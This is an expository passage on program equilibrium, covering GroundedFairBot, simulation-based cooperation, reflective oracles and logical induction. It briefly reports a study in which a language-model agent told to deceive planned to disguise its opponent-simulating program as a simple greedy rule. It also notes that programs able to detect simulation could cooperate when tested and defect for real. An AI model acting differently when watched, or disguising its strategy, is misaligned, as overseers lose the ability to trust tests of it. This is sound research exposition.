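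A good guess helps only if a proof exists. Against DefectBot, FairBot_k has to try every text of up to k symbols before it defects, whereas a program that simulates DefectBot finds almost at once that it defects.

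## Cooperation through simulation

FairBot_k cooperates only after it finds a proof that its opponent will. A simpler way to find out what a program does is to run it. MirrorBot runs its opponent and copies the result:

```
MirrorBot(X):
    return X(MirrorBot)
```

MirrorBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, and each match takes one simulation. MirrorBot also works well if only one player uses it. If Ann submits MirrorBot and Bob knows this before he writes his program, Bob is in effect choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so his best choice is to cooperate.

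But two MirrorBots never reach a decision. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and no run can return a move until the run inside it does. Two FairBots avoid this regress because a proof can establish what a program does without running it.

### Cooperating without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the regress with a random choice:

```
GroundedFairBot(X):
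    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

Here ε is a small positive number, say 0.05. When two copies play each other, each run has a 5% chance of returning C without simulating anything. Every run further up the chain of simulations copies that C, so both players cooperate however long the chain is. The running time is random, and the chain contains at least n nested simulations with probability (1 − ε)^n.

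| Nested simulations | Probability of at least this many, for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 0.004% |

These probabilities shrink towards zero, so the programs halt with probability 1, although no fixed number of steps is always enough. The average number of nested simulations is the sum of the probabilities for every n, (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 here. For small ε, this is about 1/ε.

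Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the real move to the last, so every round before the last happens only in simulation.

In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) suggests to Oesterheld that the repeated simulation is a little wasteful, because a Löbian proof has a fixed length while the simulations get longer as ε gets smaller. Oesterheld agrees, but replies that a clever compiler could recognise that copying C any number of times gives C, and skip the simulations.

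### How small ε must be

With the payoffs used so far, a player gets 2 points if the other player cooperates, plus 1 point for defecting.

Suppose Bob submits GroundedFairBot, and Ann submits a program that defects against it with probability q. Bob's program simulates Ann's with fresh random numbers, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)q. Ann's expected payoff is

2(1 − (1 − ε)q) + q = 2 − (1 − 2ε)q.

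If ε is at most 1/2, Ann can't do better than q = 0, so two copies of GroundedFairBot are a program equilibrium. With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects earns 1.1 points instead of 2.

The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a table in which each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector gets 4, which raises the limit to 2/3. The players can also choose different values of ε, and one of them can choose 0, so GroundedFairBot cooperates with MirrorBot.

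Unlike FairBot, GroundedFairBot is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it cooperates 5% of the time, so it earns 0.95 points on average instead of 1. Reducing ε to 0.001 cuts the loss from 0.05 points to 0.001, but two copies playing each other then need 999 nested simulations on average.

An opponent that tosses a coin exploits GroundedFairBot more often, because the simulated toss and the real one can differ. In about 26% of matches, GroundedFairBot cooperates while the opponent defects. The opponent still averages 1.55 points, less than the 2 it could have had.

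GroundedFairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, even though defecting would earn it an extra point. Oesterheld told Filan that this may not be a mistake if a skilled author wrote the opponent. Such an author might pick a program at random from a list. The first program on the list is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that meets CooperateBot can't tell whether the match is real or a simulation run by the second program. If the opponent is more likely to be a beginner's mistake, defecting makes more sense.

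### Three or more players

With three players, GroundedFairBot would have to simulate both of the others, and each simulation could start two more. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that the programs then usually run forever. Let h be the probability that a run halts. A run halts if it cooperates at once or if both of its simulations halt, so for ε = 0.05

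h = 0.05 + 0.95h².

The solutions are 1 and 1/19, and the smaller one is the true probability, about 5%.

Each program could instead simulate one other player, chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, because a program that detects a defection can punish everyone by defecting. It fails when the punishment has to target the right player. Suppose Ann can only move points from Bob to Carol or from Carol to Bob. If Bob defects in Ann's simulation, he may be reacting to Carol's defection in a nested simulation, so Ann doesn't know whom to punish.

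Cooper and colleagues solve this by treating random numbers as part of a program's input, so a program can choose the random numbers for its simulations. All players receive the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the list starts 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, the count is three.

A program with a count of zero moves immediately. A program with a count of three runs everyone's program, including its own, on the list with the first number removed, then the first two, then the first three. The simulated programs have counts of two, one and zero, so no chain of simulations is longer than three. The program then bases its move on all the simulated moves, treating them as the earlier rounds of a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round.

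The number of simulations grows exponentially with the count, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1. But most of the simulations are duplicates, so the expected time becomes finite if the programs store and reuse their results.

### What simulation can sustain

With a shared list, these programs can sustain almost any agreement. Cooper and colleagues prove that for small enough ε, an outcome can be a program equilibrium if every player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means more than 1 point each. This includes unfair agreements, such as one where Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates 60% of the time, which gives Ann an average of 1.2 points and Bob 2.4.

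Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs that compare each other's text. Simulation removes the need for identical text, but the players still have to agree on a source of random numbers and how to use it. Oesterheld told Filan that this is a drawback compared with the original two-player program. If the players choose different values of ε, their programs still halt, but the match no longer corresponds to a repeated game.

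A player might also use private random numbers to make a deviation unpredictable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine in general whether a program's move depends on such numbers. The programs therefore check whether another program reads its private numbers at all, and can punish it if it does.

Without a shared list, each program simulates its own version of events. One program may detect a defection that another misses, so they can't punish it together. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces:

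- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing.
- If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

With a shared list, the pirates can sustain full cooperation, because the other two can hold a defector to 9 gold pieces. Without one, a pirate can gain by defecting with probability 3/4. The other two each detect this independently, with probability at most 3/4, so both hire the lawyer at most 9/16 of the time, and the defector averages 10.75 gold pieces. If they punish by defecting instead, the defector still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that use each other's code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without a shared list, unless they punish others by refusing to halt.

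Shared random numbers matter much less if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's move. Mild punishments by different players then add up, even if the players don't act together. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here is such a game, and Ann's problem with Bob and Carol can be solved the same way.

Testing a program several times can also help. Suppose Ann has $3 and can send it to Bob, which doubles it to $6. Bob can keep everything or return $4. Ann's program simulates Bob's and sends the money only if Bob's program returns $4 in every simulation. A program that always returns $4 earns Bob $2. If Ann's program runs one simulation, Bob could raise his average to $2.25 with a program that randomly keeps everything a quarter of the time. If it runs two, that program would earn him only about $1.69 on average.

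### Proof-based programs against simulators

Oesterheld showed in 2022 that FairBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate with each other. Let F be "FairBot cooperates with GroundedFairBot", and let G be "GroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever random numbers it draws".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □G → F | FairBot's code |
| 2 | F → G | GroundedFairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot |
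| 3 | □G → G | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | G | Löb's theorem |

FairBot finds the proof of G and cooperates. PA has no built-in theory of probability, but the reasoning here doesn't require one. If ε is 1/2^n, GroundedFairBot can make its random choice by reading n random bits, and a proof in PA can cover each of the finitely many cases.

PrudentBot has a stricter condition. It cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot, and GroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the condition to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, they cooperate if θ is 0.9, but PrudentBot defects if θ is 0.99.

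With a suitable θ, FairBot, PrudentBot, GroundedFairBot and CIMCIC cooperate with one another, and every pair is a program equilibrium. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". CliqueBot still defects against all four. The note mostly ignores limits on proof length, which matter for PrudentBot in particular.

### Choosing between proof and simulation

| | FairBot_k | GroundedFairBot |
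|---|---|---|
| Assumes | a sound proof system | an opponent that halts and can't tell a simulation from a real match |
| Against a program that always defects | never cooperates | cooperates with probability ε |
| Work against a copy | finding one proof | about 1/ε nested simulations |
| Work against DefectBot | trying every text of up to k symbols | at most one simulation |
| Fails to cooperate with | cooperators without a short enough proof | cooperators that take too long to run |

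Simulation has a clear advantage over proof when the opponent's code is hard to understand. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, whereas running the network is easy. But a simulator has to run all of its opponent's computation. If FairBot_k searches for proofs in alphabetical order, GroundedFairBot usually has to run the whole search.

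These models assume that an opponent can't recognise a simulation, which is a strong assumption outside them. A program that could check the time or contact its author might cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real match. FairBot_k doesn't have this weakness if its proof covers everything the opponent's move depends on.

Oesterheld argued that simulation takes less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues reply that proof can take less, because two FairBots that try the right proof first finish almost at once. This shortcut and the compiler that skips simulations both work best between programs designed to meet similar programs, so neither helps much against an unfamiliar opponent. Levine reports that the Lean project by Duclaux and colleagues has an automated pipeline that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs, which may make proofs easier to use in practice.

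### What language models write

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind. They first tested whether models could understand such programs by giving them 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and having them predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that use randomness.

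In the main experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. Each program received its opponent's code. After each match, the model could read the opponent's program and write a new one of its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran ten series of ten matches. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive where it helped.

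The agents usually took each other's programs into account when writing new ones. A second model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of new programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But the programs themselves read their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

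In the coin game, one deceptive agent came close to simulating its opponent. Its program predicted the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result. The agent planned to disguise this as a simple greedy rule. To make the predictions, the program used a rule the agent had copied from the opponent's previous program instead of running the opponent's current code.

In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code. The model wrote the two programs in each match independently, yet they cooperated in 85.5% of moves, whereas CliqueBot would have defected every time the texts differed. After a round of mutual cooperation, the programs cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

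Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe no programs that search for proofs, and they did no formal verification themselves. This is weak evidence about whether models would use proofs if they could, because the instructions offered tools for reading code, handling text and generating random numbers, but no theorem prover. Each match also lasted many rounds, so a program could learn about its opponent from the opponent's earlier moves, which is impossible in the one-shot games that FairBot and GroundedFairBot play.

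## Probabilities in place of proofs

GroundedFairBot avoids an endless chain of simulations by sometimes acting at random. Randomness and degrees of belief also help with self-reference. In the Contrary program and the paradoxes of belief, both answers to a yes-or-no question are wrong. A system that can answer "50% likely" instead may be able to answer consistently.

### A liar sentence with a probability

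Let P(φ) be the probability a system assigns to the sentence φ. Suppose P follows the laws of probability and assigns every theorem of PA probability 1, so that provably equivalent sentences have the same probability. Suppose also the language has a symbol for P. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence L equivalent to "P(L) is less than 1/2".

If the system knows its own probabilities exactly, L leads to a contradiction:

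- If P(L) is less than 1/2, the system is certain of this. But this is what L states, so P(L) is 1.
- If P(L) is 1/2 or more, the system is certain of this too, and therefore certain that L is false. So P(L) is 0.

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a tiny amount of ignorance removes the contradiction. Their principle is that for all rational numbers a and b,

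if a < P(φ) < b, then P gives probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b".

The system can determine its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but not exactly. P(L) can now be 1/2. The system assigns probability 1 to P(L) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any narrower interval around 1/2, but it assigns probability 1/2 to P(L) being below 1/2. A fixed-point theorem shows that some P obeys the principle for all sentences at once. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth.

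One drawback of the loophole is that the system assigns probability 1 to a false sentence. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. So P(G) is 1, and G is false.

The system obeys the principle but can't be certain that it does, just as PA is consistent but can't prove its own consistency. If the system were certain that it obeys the principle, and also certain that P follows the laws of probability, it could repeat the argument about G and become certain that P(G) is 1. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.

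No program can calculate P either, even approximately. With such a program, we could go through all sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences above zero. The accepted sentences would form a complete and consistent extension of PA that a computer could recognise, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

### An oracle for programs that consult it

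Agents need to predict other programs, including programs trying to predict them. An oracle for the halting problem doesn't help, because it answers questions only about programs that don't consult it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that can also answer questions about programs that consult it.

The programs can toss coins and consult the oracle. Each question names a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a probability p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is *reflective* if it always answers like this:

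| Probability that M returns 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| more than p | always yes |
| less than p | always no |
| exactly p | yes or no, at random, with any probabilities |

Each answer is independent of the others, even if a program repeats the same question. The oracle's behaviour affects what M does, so it isn't obvious that any oracle can meet these conditions. Here is the program that causes trouble for ordinary checkers:

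```
Opposite():
    if the oracle says that Opposite returns 1
       with probability greater than 1/2:
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that Opposite returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were greater than 1/2, Opposite would return 1 less than half the time, and the oracle would always have to answer no, so q would be 0. If q were less than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so q would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so q must be 1/2. Opposite then returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the table allows a random answer. If the program asks about 0.8 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning gives q = 0.2.

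Fallenstein and colleagues prove, again with a fixed-point theorem, that some oracle meets the conditions for all programs at once. A stronger version of the result also covers programs that may run forever. The oracle answers as if those endless runs had returned 0 or 1, and the conditions do not fix how their probability is divided between the two.

### How the oracle produces Nash equilibria

Suppose an agent has to choose between actions 0 and 1. It could run a model of the world once with each action and compare the results, but if the world contains another agent that does the same, both runs may go on forever. An agent with a reflective oracle can instead ask the oracle how the results compare, without running the model.

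Let u₀ and u₁ be the payoffs from the two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that runs the world with each action and then returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. E returns 1 more than half the time exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 more than half the time, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. For example, if action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, dividing by $20 gives scaled payoffs of 1 and 0.75. E then returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20.

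The agent asks only one question, so it always halts. Another agent's world model can therefore contain it without starting a regress. Each agent can model others exactly as powerful as itself.

In matching pennies, player 1 wins if the coins match. Let h₁ and h₂ be the players' probabilities of choosing heads, and let action 1 be heads. Player 1's program E returns 1 with probability h₂, and player 2's returns 1 with probability 1 − h₁. If h₂ were greater than 1/2, player 1 would always choose heads, so player 2 would always choose tails and h₂ would be 0. The other cases where h₁ or h₂ differs from 1/2 fail in the same way, so h₁ = h₂ = 1/2. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to tied comparisons, not from either player deliberately tossing a coin.

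Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly, and that every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. The equilibria are the same as in classical game theory, even though the players here are ordinary programs within the world instead of being listed separately from it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both agents defect. If action 1 is to cooperate and the payoffs are divided by 3, E returns 1 with probability 1/3. The agents model each other as well as any agents could, but they judge each action with the opponent's move held fixed, whereas FairBot makes its move depend on a proof about its opponent's move.

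### The grain of truth problem

So far, the agents have known what programs they face. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn each other's strategies while playing the same game over and over. Each player starts with probabilities for the others' possible strategies, updates them after every round, and plays the best reply. If each player's initial beliefs give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

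This condition is hard to meet when every player learns, because the players' beliefs have to cover a class of strategies that also includes the best replies to those beliefs. One small class that works in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma consists of strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects such an opponent does best by cooperating until the opponent seems about to defect and then defecting, and this strategy is also in the class. If tit for tat is added to the class, the best reply may lie outside it.

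Larger classes usually fail because a learner has to be more powerful than anything it considers possible. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment but is uncomputable. AIXI therefore does not consider worlds that contain another AIXI.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proposes the class of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can play, which includes every computable strategy. A program with the oracle can compute beliefs spread over the whole class and a best response to them, since it can choose between two actions with one query about which has the higher value. The best responses therefore belong to the class.

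This seems to conflict with earlier impossibility results, which *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) examines in detail. John Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also has a deterministic one that only picks moves the first would make with at least some fixed probability. The new class doesn't meet this condition because it includes a strategy that, in round t, consults the oracle and does the opposite of what program number t would probably do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some program number t, so this strategy differs from it in round t.

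Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another such result, in which each payoff changes by a small random amount. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so the players don't randomise and never learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their own proof covers only a countable set of games, which excludes arbitrary random changes. In their proof, the oracle creates the ties by using its freedom in dealing with programs that never halt to adjust the players' beliefs until the two values are exactly equal. It's hard to see what would adjust real players' beliefs this way.

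### Players who don't know the game

A player who doesn't know the rules may also never change strategy, because it believes so strongly that any change will lead to zero reward forever. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players play matching pennies. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always chooses heads, so player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins the rest. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but with suitable initial beliefs neither ever does. Play doesn't approach an equilibrium, even though each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

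Leike and colleagues solve this with *Thompson sampling*. Each player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, plays the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. This makes players explore enough to learn. For any ε greater than 0, the probability that a player could gain more than ε by switching strategies tends to zero, even if the players don't know at first that they have opponents.

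Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, report that the earlier paper didn't fully prove its claim about Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and simply play best replies. They supply a proof. They also extend the result about unknown games from two actions to any finite number, and allow different players to have different actions.

### Why nobody can run the oracle

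A quantity is *limit-computable* if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that approach the correct value. The program doesn't have to indicate how close its guesses are. For example, whether a program T halts is limit-computable. Another program can run T, guessing "no" until T halts and "yes" from then on. Its guesses are eventually right, but if the guess is still "no" after a billion steps, there is no general way to tell whether it will change.

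Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. At stage k, their method builds a table of answers to the first k questions, using only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^k. It runs each program for k steps and rejects any table that these runs contradict. If no acceptable table extends the current one, the method backtracks. Each part of the table eventually stops changing, but the method doesn't indicate when this has happened.

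No program can compute the probabilities of the oracle's answers to a chosen accuracy. If one could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle says yes to any given question, a second program could use it on the question "Do I return 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" and return 0 if the result is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. This second program is deterministic, so the oracle must either always answer yes or always answer no. An accuracy of 1/3 is enough to tell which, and the program then returns the value that makes the oracle's answer wrong. Opposite avoided this contradiction because it received only a single random answer, not the probability of a yes.

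### The same oracle for everyone

A reflective oracle is right about programs that consult that same oracle. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet at the cinema or the theatre and don't mind which. Both going to the cinema is one Nash equilibrium and both going to the theatre is another, so there's a reflective oracle for each. Each oracle would be right if both players used it, but if Ann consults the first and Bob the second, she waits at the cinema while he waits at the theatre.

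The shared oracle therefore determines in advance which equilibrium the players expect. Players could agree on an oracle by running the same search, with the questions in the same order. But this requires a detailed convention, much as CliqueBot's programmers have to agree on every character, and players who stop at different stages may still have different tables.

Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for players in general. They think it may suit members of a common culture, parts of a single mind, or an agent that predicts its own behaviour. The difficulty arises when both players use an oracle, which is the case the oracle was meant to handle. An opponent without an oracle poses no problem, because the class already includes every ordinary program.

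### A market in sentences

Logical induction gives up exact answers in return for an algorithm that a computer could run in principle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market for shares in sentences of arithmetic. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Its price on day n, P_n(φ), serves as the probability of φ on that day. A slow theorem prover publishes more theorems every day. On day n, for example, it might publish all those with PA proofs of at most n characters.

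The traders are programs that use the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell on day n, in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains grow without bound, counting only the outcomes that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

To see why this leads to sensible prices, suppose a program can quickly write down a series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, though their proofs may be extremely long. If φ_n cost 80 cents or less on day n for infinitely many n, a trader could keep buying and make at least 20 cents a share once the proofs appeared. It could limit its risk by waiting for old shares to pay out before buying more. So the price of φ_n on day n must approach $1, and it can do so long before the proof of φ_n appears.

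Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a market by combining the traders into one and limiting how much each can lose. On day n, their algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The combined trader's gains over all days therefore add up to at most $1.

Suitable prices exist because each trader's orders have to change continuously with the price. If a trader could buy a sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, it would trade at every price. If its orders change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price at which it does neither. For the sentences "my price on day n is below 80 cents", the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, and gets so close that no trader can predict which side it will fall on.

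### What a market can learn about proofs

The market can estimate the truth of sentences that short proofs can't settle. AntiBot_k defects against itself, but PA has no proof of this with at most k symbols. A program can easily write down these sentences for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and PA proves each of them. The price on day k of "AntiBot_k defects against itself" therefore approaches $1 as k grows. The number of days doesn't measure computation, though, because the algorithm may do far more work on day k than a search through short proofs would take.

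For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's price on day n for "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1 as n increases. The same holds for stronger systems such as ZFC, if they're consistent. But the price of "PA is consistent", which puts no limit on proof length, approaches a value strictly between $0 and $1.

Further evidence can't close this gap. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can have logically consistent beliefs in the limit and also become certain of every true statement about all numbers as it checks more and more numbers.

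### Trusting one's later prices

In the market, the price of a sentence today approaches its expected price on any given later day. A mature market doesn't price a share at 30 cents while expecting it to be worth 90 cents tomorrow. A stronger result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust, says roughly this:

Given that the later price of φ will be above p, the probability of φ today is at least about p.

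For example, an agent in charge of a dam may doubt today that a gate setting is safe. But if it supposes that on Friday, after more thought, it will consider the setting more than 95% likely to be safe, its estimate today under that supposition should be at least about 95%.

This is close to □φ → φ, which PA can't prove in general because of the Löbian obstacle. But the market's trust is only approximate, with errors that shrink over time, and there is an exception for sentences about the price itself. Let φ be "this sentence's price on Friday will be below 50 cents". If the price on Friday is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so trusting that price would be a mistake. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one. Given only that Friday's price will be very close to 50 cents, the market's probability for φ is about 50%.

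The proof of Löb's theorem used a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ". The market version uses a series of sentences S_n, each equivalent to "if the price of S_n on day n is at least p, then φ". Let φ be "17 is even". Since φ is false, S_n is equivalent to "the price of S_n on day n is below p", and its price approaches p, as with the 80-cent sentences. In PA, Löb's argument proves S and then φ. In the market, the price of S_n stays too close to p for any trader to tell whether the condition holds, while the price of "17 is even" goes to zero.

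The theorem is about one market's trust in its own later prices, so an agent that hands control of the dam to a successor can apply the theorem only if the successor continues the same series of prices.

### One decision on one day

Levine suggests that an agent use logical induction when it meets an unfamiliar program and has no proof of what the program will do. The agent could use the price of the sentence "my opponent cooperates with me" as its degree of confidence that the sentence is true.

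However, the guarantees apply only in the limit as n goes to infinity, not to any particular day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. A market could price "closing the gates in a flood is safe" at 99 cents for the first billion days and still meet the definition. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct may do better, but they describe its known convergence rates as poor and the algorithm itself as impractical. It also cannot focus on the sentences that matter for a decision.

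Many of the theorems concern long series of similar sentences. If an agent plays against thousands of programs from the same source, a pattern in their behaviour should eventually show up in the prices. A single match gives traders only one sentence to bet on, and a trader that can win only a limited amount doesn't exploit the market. The price for an important one-off match could therefore be badly wrong.
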